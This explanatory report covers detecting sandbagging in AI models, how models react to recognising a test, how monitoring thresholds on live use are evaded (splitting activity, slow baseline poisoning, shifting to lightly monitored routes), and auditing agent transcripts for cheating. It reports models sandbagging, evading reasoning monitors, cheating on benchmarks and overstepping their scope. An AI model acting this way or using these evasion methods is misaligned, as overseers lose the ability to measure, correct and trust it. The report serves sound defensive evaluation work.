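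*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, is the most thorough test of detection. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. They trained two of them to sandbag, meaning to perform like a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. One, called Cedar, underperformed on many kinds of task, and the other, Oak, only on hacking puzzles. The password let the red team prove that the models still had the ability. The other three models were harmless, but two had odd habits, such as switching languages, that might look suspicious. A blue team of similar size had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how many there were. It could also examine a small model that it knew to be harmless.

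| | Phase 1: reading, prompting and internal probes | Phase 2: training allowed as well |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 160 person-hours | 80 person-hours |
| Sandbaggers caught | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Harmless models flagged | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Models classified correctly | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Coin flips would have classified two or three of the five correctly. In phase 1 the blue team concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. It also flagged a harmless model, which was a copy of the trusted small model padded to look bigger. The team had expected better performance from a model of that size. The team's stated confidence may be misleading, since the rules rewarded firm answers. In an easier practice game with five other models, a blue team caught one of two sandbaggers in 40 person-hours and raised no false alarms.

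Ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge. Their sandbagging models also differ from the ones a gate's builder has most reason to fear. Training taught these models directly when to do badly, so they didn't need to reason about it, and reading their reasoning didn't reveal the sandbagging. A model that had to work out for itself when to underperform might reveal this in its reasoning. But a trained habit may be easier to remove than underperformance that serves some goal of the model's own. The results show that a bad-faith developer could build a model that is hard to catch, but they are weak evidence about how often models would sandbag unprompted or how easily testers would notice.

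OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra contains a warning with the same limit. In adversarial tests, the model could strategically underperform without being detected by OpenAI's monitors, which read its reasoning. OpenAI had instructed it to evade them, so the tests show that Astra can sandbag undetected, but not whether it would without that instruction.

### Recognising a test

A model can sandbag selectively only if it can tell when someone is testing it, as Volkswagen's cars could. Testers usually measure this evaluation awareness by having another model search the tested model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during a training run.

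Newer models mention being tested more often in their reasoning. In Apollo's tests for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra did so in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's figure was 50.6%. OpenAI found lower rates, 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, when it replayed real coding tasks from its own staff. Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's safety report, that evaluation awareness is also much higher in Google's model. Anthropic reports a significant rise for Claude Sonnet 5.

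These rates miss any awareness that the model doesn't write down. That gap may be growing, because OpenAI found that Astra controls what appears in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Anthropic therefore also looks inside the model. An investigating model reviews each transcript with interpretability tools, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A score of 6 means that the judge linked the awareness to a choice the model made, so a passing remark isn't enough. These percentages can't be compared with Apollo's, because Apollo used different tasks and a different definition.

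### Reacting to a test

A model may notice that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. In a post, cheema objects that Anthropic reported how often this awareness shaped a choice, but not whether it made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. OpenAI similarly distinguishes "metagaming", where a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, from "oversight gaming", where it acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. A monitor sorts the cases by reading the model's reasoning, but OpenAI acknowledges that this can't establish cause.

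Rerunning a test with one cue changed can show whether a low score depends on the model recognising that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that offered an improper shortcut, with and without a line saying that they were in a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1 took it in 57% and 53%. On this task, an openly labelled test would have understated Fable 5.2's use of the shortcut about fivefold. The author calls the results very tentative, and they come from a single task, chosen because it had produced the most telling change in earlier work.

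Awareness of being tested may also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although their reasoning mentioned a test far more often there (57.0–83.7% of cases, against 4.6–23.5% in real use). What a model thought the test was about seemed to matter more than whether it suspected one. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions. The situations that led to the wrong guess may also have been harder, and the test cases only approximately matched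 the real ones.

Models can also mistake a real environment for a test. OpenAI's card for Astra mentions earlier security incidents in which other companies' models described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope. So a model that attacks only what it believes is a simulation may still attack real systems.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests of how models choose to behave. There is little point in disguising a test of ability, because a puzzle with a hidden flag is obviously a test. The tester needs to know whether the model tries as hard as it would for a real attacker, which awareness rates don't measure.

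### Getting the best performance out of the model

Strong elicitation should come first, because a poor set-up is a more ordinary explanation for a low score than sandbagging, and the tester can usually fix it. The tester gives the model good tools, high reasoning effort, enough time and several attempts, and uses a variant that doesn't refuse. *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) recommends running the same tasks in several versions of the harness and reporting the worst case, which for a dangerous ability is the highest score. The paper draws on decades of experience with malicious software that behaves well under analysis, but it argues by analogy and offers no measurements. The number of runs grows quickly, since 300 attempts in each of four harnesses at three levels of effort means 3,600 runs.

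Prompting can also mislead. In the auditing game, the blue team tried worked examples and 16 other system prompts, including some irrelevant ones such as Bible verses. Harmless models often improved as much as the sandbaggers, and Cedar improved less than the trusted small model. Prompting is therefore a poor way to tell whether a model with a low score is sandbagging or lacks the ability.

Fine-tuning on the task worked much better. For each test, the blue team took one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem and trained the suspect model on it repeatedly. This restored Cedar's full ability, and the team finally identified it as a sandbagger. The team ran out of time before trying the method on hacking puzzles, but later analysis showed it would have raised Oak's score on those by about 35 points.

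The password had raised Oak's score by only 13 points, which suggests that much of the gain from training was not hidden ability. Training also raised a harmless model's score on science questions by 10 points. Part of any such gain may be luck, since the team kept the stage of training that gave the largest improvement. These errors make fine-tuning an unreliable way to show that a model is sandbagging, but they matter less for a gate. If the gate uses the score after fine-tuning, nobody has to decide why the earlier score was low, and any overestimate risks a false stop rather than a false pass. Taylor and colleagues likewise recommend that developers focus on removing possible sandbagging for now.

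Fine-tuning needs access to the model's weights, a correct demonstration and secure storage for the fine-tuned copy, which may be more dangerous than the original. There is no stronger model to supply demonstrations for the most capable model, and nobody can demonstrate an unsolved task. Reinforcement learning could replace demonstrations if the tester can judge results reliably, but it has nothing to reward if the model never shows the ability. The demonstration also has to come from the right task. Training Oak on other tasks did not raise its hacking score, and training models not to refuse harmful requests improved neither sandbagger.

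### Comparing scores that should agree

Comparing the low score with scores on related skills takes less work, because the developer has usually run most of those tests already. If a model finds software flaws and writes complex programs well but never completes a simple attack, the tester should look for a reason. The same goes for a large model that does worse than a smaller one from the same family. The tester can also use earlier models' scores to check the test itself. If every generation scores zero, the test may be broken.

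However, differences between models can have causes other than sandbagging. The trusted small model in the auditing game scored 97% at not losing noughts and crosses, better than some much larger models. A model that sandbags broadly can also have a consistent profile, and the red team expected Cedar's to arouse less suspicion for that reason. An odd pattern of scores is best used to decide where to spend money on fine-tuning.

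Realistic tasks reduce the chance that a model performs differently because it has noticed the test. According to Infobae, OpenAI finds that stronger models more easily notice synthetic data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools and obstacles that look contrived, so a task that seemed real to one generation may not seem real to the next. Testers can measure realism by asking a model to pick out the real transcript from a pair. When OpenAI tried this with its replayed coding tasks, the model picked the simulated transcript 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing. Aonzo and colleagues suggest "shadow" runs, in which an agent works with production-like systems while the tester blocks any irreversible action.

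Skilled staff have to build such environments and rebuild them as models improve. It is also hard to stage a convincing attack on a power station without endangering a real one. A realistic environment would not have exposed Cedar, which underperformed in every environment unless it received the password.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability tests look for signs of hidden ability in a model's internal activity. The auditing game's blue team used probes, which are simple classifiers, trained to separate honest from dishonest statements. The probes correctly gave Cedar high scores on many tasks, but harmless verbal habits such as double negatives also raised their scores, and they were no use on Oak. The blue team could not tell how far to trust them and relied mostly on other evidence. False alarms were even worse in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal,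 Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), where probes flagged about 99% of examples from harmless fine-tuned models because they were detecting the fine-tuning itself.

Another approach is to add random noise to the model and check whether its score rises. Noise normally makes a model worse, but it may also disrupt whatever is holding the model back. Taylor and colleagues tried this after the game. On tasks where a model was sandbagging, the best score with noise averaged 1.09 times the original, compared with 1.04 times on tasks where it was performing well. The two ranges overlapped too much to tell whether an individual model was sandbagging.

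Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) chose the parts to disturb more carefully in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. Attention heads are components that control which earlier words a model draws on. The researchers asked four models the same 400 multiple-choice questions twice, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly. They measured which heads were active together and found that heads within the same group were less closely connected during sandbagging. Switching off the heads that had lost the most connections recovered more of the suppressed accuracy than switching off random ones, and it lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points.

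This recovery is encouraging because removing parts of a model would not restore an ability it had really lost. But the researchers had written both prompts, so they knew which answers were honest. With a suspect model, a tester would have to tell it to sandbag, find the heads involved, and hope that unprompted sandbagging uses the same ones. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack.

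### Comparing the test with live use

The last check is whether the model behaves in use as it did in the test. OpenAI can estimate how often a new model will cause problems in use before releasing it, by taking past conversations, replacing the final reply with one from the new model and counting the problems. To test the method, it replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5 and compared the estimated rates of disallowed content with the real ones. The median error was a factor of 1.2, and errors were larger for rare problems.

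In the same kind of simulation with 54,218 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model's reasoning mentioned a test, the reduction was 57%. Those tasks therefore don't explain Astra's better result, though Astra may still have behaved better because it suspected a test without saying so.

Replaying conversations requires a lot of user data and permission to use it, so it suits developers better than outside evaluators. It is also much better at measuring common behaviour than rare ability. Few users attempt a serious cyberattack, and those who do may hide their purpose, so having no recorded successes may only mean that hardly anyone tried. But a single confirmed success would overturn a finding that the model can't do something.

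If the checks disagree, or the developer lacks the resources to run them, the developer can treat the model as capable until better evidence arrives (see the later section on auditing test runs). Aonzo and colleagues recommend repeating adversarial tests at unpredictable times after release. The developer should also repeat them when users get a new tool or a longer time limit, because the model's original failures provide no evidence about what it can do with either.

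## Setting alarm thresholds on live use

Once a model is in use, its provider can look for harm in what people do with it. Nobody can read millions of conversations, so a monitor scores each one, and people read the highest-scoring ones. The users the provider most wants to find have good reason to keep their scores low.

### From a conversation to an alarm

A typical monitor is a classifier, a small model that reads a conversation and scores how likely it is to involve a particular harm, such as help with a cyberattack. When the score reaches the monitoring threshold, an alarm sends the conversation to a person or another model for closer review. A lower threshold misses fewer harmful conversations but flags more harmless ones.

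False alarms usually outnumber true ones because serious harm is rare. Take a service with 10 million conversations a month, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that detects 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will raise 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 100}{0.9 \times 100 + 0.001 \times 9{,}999{,}900} \approx 0.009$$

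or less than 1%. At five minutes per alarm, reviewers would spend about 840 hours a month to find 90 cases, and after a hundred harmless conversations in a row they may stop reading carefully.

The table shows what happens when the provider moves the threshold. It assumes that harmful and harmless scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, with means chosen so that the second row matches the example.

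| Harmless conversations flagged | Harmful ones caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Alarms per real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98 | 100,000 | 1,021 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 10,000 | 112 |
| 0.01% | 74 | 1,000 | 14 |
| 0.001% | 54 | 100 | 3 |

A second check often works better than a higher threshold. If a more careful model checks every alarm in the second row, keeping 90% of the real ones and clearing 99% of the false ones, reviewers receive 81 real cases and 100 false ones. The higher threshold in the last row produces as many false alarms but catches only 54 real cases.

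The provider also has to know these rates. By the same rule that gave the bounds for failed hacking attempts, confirming a false-alarm rate of 0.001% takes about 300,000 harmless conversations with no alarms. The detection rate is harder to establish because the provider knows of few real harmful conversations. Its staff can write examples, but a user trying to avoid the monitor will probably write differently.

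Some monitors track the total number of flags instead of single conversations. With 10,000 false alarms a month, chance alone gives the total a standard deviation of about 100. An alarm set three standard deviations above normal would go off only after about 300 extra flags, which would take about 333 extra harmful conversations. Harmful use could therefore quadruple without setting off the alarm. Real traffic also varies more than it would by chance alone.

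### Splitting activity into small pieces

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury. A customer with $27,000 could try to avoid a report by making three deposits of $9,000. Doing so is a federal crime called structuring, even if the customer earned the money legally. Banks must also add together the cash deposits they know were made by or for the same person in one business day, so three deposits on one day count as one. This rule doesn't combine deposits made on different days, so the bank has to notice the pattern and can file a separate report of suspicious activity.

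AI providers face a similar problem with accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's answers. It reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. The average is about 700 exchanges per account, which an honest programmer could easily reach.

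The individual requests could look harmless too. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. The campaign became visible when variations of that prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In DeepSeek's case, accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Anthropic thinks they did this to increase speed and reliability and to avoid detection.

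Anthropic competes with all three companies, and it argues for export controls on chips in the same post. It published totals and descriptions but no logs outsiders could check, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) attributes the figures to the company. The figures are reasonable evidence that monitors have to deal with splitting, but the exact counts and the names of those responsible depend on Anthropic's own account.

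Adding up activity across accounts helps because a weak signal is clearer in a larger sample. If 1% of ordinary requests and 3% of requests in a campaign look like attempts to collect training data, an account that sends 20 requests will probably have none that look suspicious in either case. Among 10,000 requests from 500 linked accounts, the expected count is 100 for ordinary use and 300 for a campaign, and the ordinary count typically varies by only about 10 by chance.

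The provider first has to work out which accounts belong together. A shared payment card is good evidence, but a shared network address may only mean that two people attend the same university. Anthropic describes a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Mixing lowers the share of suspicious requests, so a threshold on that share can miss the campaign. A threshold on the number of suspicious requests is harder to evade this way, but it wrongly flags more heavy users.

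### A baseline that follows the traffic

Many monitors raise an alarm when activity departs from normal, so they need a baseline. If a provider compares each week's flags with the previous week's and sets the alarm at a 20% rise, growth of 15% a week will never trigger it, even though the number of flags will quadruple in ten weeks. A comparison with a fixed starting week would raise the alarm in the second week.

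*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied this problem in a detector of unusual internet traffic. The detector used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the main ways in which many measurements vary together. It learned these patterns from a week of traffic on Abilene, an American research network, and raised an alarm when too much of the new traffic didn't fit them. Each week it retrained on the latest data, leaving out whatever it had flagged. An attacker who planned to flood a route could first add irregular traffic there, so that the detector would learn to accept large swings.

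*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) reports that the detector missed 3.67% of simulated attacks after training on clean data. An attacker who could see traffic only where it entered the network increased this to 28% by adding enough traffic to raise the average volume on the affected links by 10% for one week. An attacker with an unrealistically complete view of the network increased it to 38%.

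Slow poisoning was less conspicuous. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) first reported that half of the attacks escaped detection when traffic grew by 5% a week for three weeks. The 2009 paper's multi-week tests used simulated traffic because the real network changed too much for the detector to work reliably from one week to the next. A defender with real data would therefore have found it harder to tell poisoning from ordinary change.

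The defence in the 2009 paper was to replace statistics that a few extreme readings can move. The original detector measured spread by the standard deviation. The new one used the median absolute deviation,

$$\mathrm{MAD} = 1.486 \times \mathrm{median}\,|r_i - \mathrm{median}(r)|$$

where $r_i$ are the readings and the constant makes the result match the standard deviation for normally distributed data. It also set its alarm threshold using medians.

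In an invented example, a monitor counts 95, 97, 98, 99, 100, 100, 101, 102, 103 and 105 flags over ten days. An alarm set three standard deviations above the mean would go off at about 109, and so would one set three MADs above the median. If someone pushes the last two counts up to 130, the first threshold rises to 145 while the second stays at 109. A later day with 140 flags would then trigger only the second alarm.

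In Nelson's tests of poisoning over a single week, the robust detector roughly halved the share of attacks that escaped at any given amount of added traffic. Halving the 28% escape rate still leaves 14%, nearly four times the rate on clean data. The two detectors performed similarly on clean data. But medians stop helping once manipulated readings approach half of the total. Shifting about half of the readings by a constant amount worked as well against the robust detector as against the old one, although the effect was small in both cases.

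Limiting how much any one customer contributes to the baseline is also sensible. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* studies a detector that updates its baseline as data arrive, and derives bounds on how effective poisoning can be when the attacker controls all or only some of the traffic. A cap per customer works only if the provider can recognise when several accounts belong to the same customer.

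Poisoning can also cause false alarms. Rubinstein's *Secure Learning and Learning for Security* describes a spam filter that blocked 40% of legitimate messages after an attacker supplied 1% of its training messages. A provider whose monitor gave that many false alarms might raise the threshold or switch the monitor off, which would help the attacker.

### Moving to where coverage is thin

Monitors rarely cover every product, language and type of account equally well. The networks that Anthropic describes spread their requests across Anthropic's own service and other companies' cloud platforms. They set up fraudulent accounts most often through programmes for education, security research and start-ups, where Anthropic has since tightened its checks.

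*Monitoring One Channel Is Not Communication Control* (Liu and Xia, 2026) measured this kind of movement in a simple game. A sender learned to tell a receiver which of four targets was correct, and each correct answer earned 1 point. The main route carried no penalty and delivered 98% of the messages sent through it. The side route carried a penalty of 0.08 points and delivered 84%. Without a monitor, the agents sent 14% of messages by the side route.

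In one version, a monitor then inspected 90% of messages on the main route and 5% on the side route, and each inspection cost the agents 0.8 points. Assuming that a receiver who gets no message guesses correctly a quarter of the time, the expected earnings per message were roughly

$$\text{main: } 0.985 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.265$$

$$\text{side: } 0.88 - 0.08 - 0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.76$$

The side route's share rose to 80% in one batch of 20 runs and 70% in another. With a monitor that learned to read the messages and penalised the ones it understood, the shares were 84% and 71%. When that monitor covered both routes equally, the shares fell to 27% and 26%.

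The agents evaded the learning monitor by sending most of their messages where it seldom looked. They still answered 91% of questions correctly, although the monitor could read about 90% of the messages it inspected. A supervisor who counted only messages on the main route would have seen a large fall and might have called the monitor a success. Even equal coverage of the routes didn't stop the communication. In a separate test, Liu and Xia made the penalty for sending any message larger than the reward for a correct answer, and 18 of 20 pairs stopped sending messages.

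The agents were given two routes and didn't have to discover one, and Liu and Xia don't claim that current language-model agents behave this way. The game is therefore better evidence about measurement than about how agents behave. When a provider tightens monitoring in one product, it should watch for a rise in similar activity elsewhere before concluding that the activity has stopped.

### When enforcement changes the data

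Splitting, slow poisoning and displacement all make past data a poor guide to what will happen once the provider enforces a threshold. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of this problem. It calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

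In their notation, $\theta$ is the model or rule in use, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that results from using it. The quantity to minimise is the performative risk,

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

where $\ell$ measures the error on a case $Z$. Ordinary training uses data from the old rule, so it estimates the error of the new rule on cases that the new rule will change. The usual response is to retrain on each new round of data. A rule is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same rule back.

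Take a monitor that scores conversations from 0 to 100. Each month the provider sets the threshold $t$ to the level that would have caught 90% of the previous month's harmful conversations. Users respond to the current threshold, and next month's comes out as

$$t_{\text{next}} = 30 + 0.5\,t$$

Starting at 80, the threshold moves to 70, 65 and 62.5 and settles at 60. If users instead always stay ten points further down, so that $t_{\text{next}} = t - 10$, the threshold keeps falling until it flags everyone. This matches the main result in Perdomo and colleagues' paper, that retraining settles if the error function is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to the rule, but otherwise may not.

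A stable threshold isn't necessarily a good one. At a threshold of 60, the monitor again catches 90% of harmful conversations, but it flags many more harmless ones than it did at 80. Perdomo and colleagues likewise distinguish stable models from those with the lowest performative risk, though they prove that the two are close together under certain conditions.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can settle even when the model strongly influences the data. This requires a target with some component that the model doesn't affect, and a suitable form of regularisation, which keeps the model from changing too freely. For a monitor, such a component might be whether a piece of code can break into a computer. A record of past alarms would be a worse target because it depends on what earlier versions of the monitor flagged. The theorem gives no estimate of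 how much harm the monitor will miss once it has settled.

The example also assumed that the provider knew about all of last month's harmful conversations. In practice, it learns about most of them from its own alarms. If harmful users' scores fall below the threshold, their conversations also disappear from the training data, and the measured detection rate may even improve.

Training a model against its monitor can teach it to hide the behaviour the monitor is meant to catch rather than stop it. OpenAI says it keeps a model's reasoning from the automated graders that score the model in training, so that the model isn't rewarded for reasoning that merely looks innocent. This removes a quick way to correct misbehaviour that appears in the reasoning, but it makes a monitor that reads the reasoning after release more likely to work.

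### Comparing the responses

| Response | Helps against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting per actor | Splitting | The provider may link strangers or miss real links |
| Fixed reference period | Gradual shifts in the baseline | Honest changes in use set off alarms; the period may already include abuse |
| Robust statistics | Manipulation of a minority of readings | Little protection once manipulated readings approach half |
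| Random audits below the threshold | Evasion on a large scale | They seldom find rare harm |
| Several independent signals | Evasion of a single monitor | Signals may share the same errors |
| Undisclosed threshold | Users who stay just under the line | Users can infer it, and people it wrongly flags can't easily challenge it |

A provider can compare current use with both a fixed reference period and a moving one with little extra effort. The moving one helps detect sudden jumps, and the fixed one helps detect slow growth. When both the service and its honest use have changed, staff should choose a new reference period and check a sample of it by hand, rather than let the system update the reference automatically.

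Random audits can find problems that affect a sizeable share of traffic, but they almost never find rare ones. In the opening example, the monitor misses 10 harmful conversations out of 10 million, and a random sample of 1,000 would almost never include one of them. If a campaign produced 1% of all traffic, the same sample would contain about ten of its conversations. Retraining also requires data that don't depend on the monitor's own alarms, and audits supply them. Audits find more problems when the provider takes more of the sample from just below the threshold and from thinly covered products, but it then needs to correct for this when estimating overall rates.

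The benefit of a second signal depends on how the provider combines it with the first. Suppose two monitors each have the rates in the opening example and make independent errors. An alarm that requires both would catch 81 harmful conversations and raise about 10 false alarms, but a user could escape it by fooling only one monitor. An alarm that requires either would catch 99 and raise about 20,000 false alarms. Independence is hard to achieve. If the second monitor repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms, the alarm that requires both would raise about 1,000 false alarms instead of 10. Two classifiers that read the same text are likely to share more errors than a classifier and a check of payment records.

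Keeping a threshold secret mainly delays gaming, because users can infer it by comparing which accounts lose access and which don't. Delaying some enforcement makes this harder but lets harmful activity continue. Deposits cluster below the public $10,000 threshold for bank reports, as firms cluster below legal cut-offs. But banks also look for suspicious patterns that have no published threshold.

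### Privacy and wrongful flags

In the opening example, about 10,000 harmless conversations a month go to review, and some will contain medical or family matters. Heavy users are more likely to be flagged by mistake. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per conversation, someone who has 1,000 conversations in a year has a 63% chance of at least one false flag. If the provider closed any account with three flags, about 8% of such users would lose access without having done anything wrong. These figures assume that errors occur at random, but a nurse who often asks about overdoses, or a security researcher who studies malware, would run a much higher risk.

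Counting per actor reduces some errors but requires more personal data. Anthropic says it traced some of the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The same records could identify ordinary users. A provider can limit the risk by storing the data that links accounts separately from conversations, deleting that data after a set period and letting reviewers see only the passages that triggered the alarm. Deletion makes slow campaigns harder to detect, so the period should depend on how quickly the harm usually develops.

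The consequence of an alarm should match the strength of the evidence. When fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, an alarm justifies a second automated check but not a ban. A human can review the case if the second check also finds a problem. Anyone who loses access should be able to appeal to someone who can see the original conversation.

Penalizing a pattern alone can hurt people who have done nothing else wrong. The US Internal Revenue Service, for example, seized money from small businesses because they had repeatedly made deposits of just under $10,000. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that most of the cases it sampled involved legally earned money. Congress restricted such seizures two years later, and the agency now needs grounds to believe that the money came from an illegal source or that the deposits were meant to conceal another crime.

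## Auditing test runs and deciding on a compromised result

An odd test score, like a string of bank deposits just under $10,000, is a reason to investigate but not proof of wrongdoing. Reviewers can use the test's transcripts to estimate how many passes the agent earned honestly. If many passes were gamed, the score may no longer show whether the gate should open, and someone has to decide on other grounds.

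### Defining a violation

Reviewers should define a violation in writing before they know which definition would let the result stand. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, counts an action as cheating if it is a shortcut to the goal that falls outside the task's scope or breaks its rules, whether or not the model intended to deceive.

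Grading severity also helps, because many violations don't affect the score. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from 0 to 3. A 1 means the evidence is ambiguous, a 2 means a clear violation had no apparent effect on the result, and a 3 means the violation changed whether the model passed. Some cases stay ambiguous under any definition. In one hacking test, Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to remember a secret key built into the target software and used it to break in. The human grader and both scanning models gave this a 1, because it was unclear whether Opus had exploited a leaked answer or made fair use of public knowledge.

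Reading some transcripts before building any tool can reveal problems that nobody would have thought to define. AISI found one in an earlier set of 6,390 transcripts, in which nine models each attempted 71 hacking tasks ten times. About 30% of one model's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of its messages in them were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model typically entered these refusals through the tool for submitting answers. These attempts counted as failures in the pass rate, so AISI couldn't tell whether the model could solve the tasks.

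### Scanning, then checking by hand

Nobody can read thousands of such transcripts in full, so evaluators use scanners, which are automated methods for finding patterns. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives a joint procedure from staff at AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations. Its running example is a scanner for refusals. A search for keywords such as "sorry" missed refusals that were worded differently, so the researchers gave a language model the whole transcript and definitions of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. On 400 samples labelled by a researcher, one model chose the right category 99% of the time.

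Cheating is harder to recognise than refusal, so a scanner for it needs more context. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a prompt that contains the known ways to cheat on a benchmark, examples of what does and doesn't count, the original score and the intended solution. Three models read each transcript. For every kind of cheating it finds, each model returns a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5. As with any other threshold, an evaluator should fix this cut-off before comparing models.

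CAISI deliberately began with overly broad scanners, which flagged every internet search or every solution that differed from the intended one. Reviewers spent some time on false alarms, but they might never have noticed a kind of cheating that no scanner flagged. Disagreements between the three models also showed where the rules were unclear.

People then have to check the flags, so they need to know where to look. Scanners sometimes claim that a transcript contains something it doesn't, and Dubois and colleagues found that requiring a citation reduces these false claims. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) builds a test on the same requirement by numbering every command in an agent's run and having the scanner return the numbers of the commands that make up the cheating.

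Reviewers who check only flagged transcripts won't find the scanner's misses, so they also need a random sample of the transcripts it passed. Ideally, they don't know what the scanner decided, as Dubois and colleagues advise. Mohl and colleagues' reviewers could see the scanner's output when they graded the final test set, which may have inflated their agreement with it.

### Measuring the scanner's errors

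Even with that advantage, the scanners in Mohl and colleagues' study made many mistakes. The table shows how well the scanners detected answers that the agent could reach by accident. The reviewers checked 333 of 1,081 transcripts.

| Scanner | Violations caught | Clean transcripts left unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 95% |
| Either of the two | 75% | 80% |
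| Average of the two, rounded down | 39% | 96% |

On these figures, only about two in five of GPT-5.4's flags were correct. The scanners did badly where they lacked context. For example, they flagged almost every transcript from one hacking benchmark, probably because the benchmark's tasks require breaking into systems.

An honest failure can look a lot like cheating because a stuck agent tries strange things. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) therefore compares attempts to cheat with honest failures rather than with clean successes, and reports that a more capable monitor separates them better. The study's main standard for a monitor allowed false alarms on up to 20% of honest failures, which is generous. If 90 runs fail honestly and 10 cheat, a monitor that catches eight of the cheating runs could also raise 18 false alarms.

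Once an evaluator knows the scanner's error rates, it can correct the score. Say a scanner flags 20 of an agent's 100 passes, and people confirm all 20. If the scanner catches 80% of gamed passes, the estimated total is

$$\frac{20}{0.8} = 25$$

Five more gamed passes are probably among the 80 that the scanner didn't flag. On a test with 125 tasks and a pass mark of 62%, subtracting only the 20 confirmed cases leaves a score of 64%, which is enough to pass, but subtracting all 25 leaves 60%, which is not. Reviewers who spot-check 20 of the 80 at random have a 23% chance of seeing none of the five.

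When nobody has checked the flags, the correction also has to allow for false alarms:

$$\text{share gamed} = \frac{q + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}{\mathrm{Se} + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}$$

Here $q$ is the share of all passes that the scanner flags, $\mathrm{Se}$ is the share of gamed passes that it flags, and $\mathrm{Sp}$ is the share of honest passes that it does not flag. If $q$ is 20%, $\mathrm{Se}$ is 80% and $\mathrm{Sp}$ is 90%, the estimate is 14%.

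The 80% is uncertain too. If it comes from catching 16 of 20 known cases, the true figure could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. The 20 confirmed cases would then imply 22 to 34 gamed passes and a corrected score of 53% to 62%. Mohl and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate needs about 100 confirmed violations, a number they struggled to find themselves. If one in ten transcripts contains a violation, finding 100 means reading around 1,000 transcripts.

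Ruling out widespread cheating takes less work. With the formula used earlier for failed hacking attempts, about 75 clean transcripts are enough to put an upper limit of 5% on the cheating rate, if reviewers catch 80% of violations. A scanner that catches half would require about 120. Both figures apply only to the model and benchmark sampled, and Dubois and colleagues advise revalidating a scanner whenever the model behind it changes.

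### Reporting what the review found

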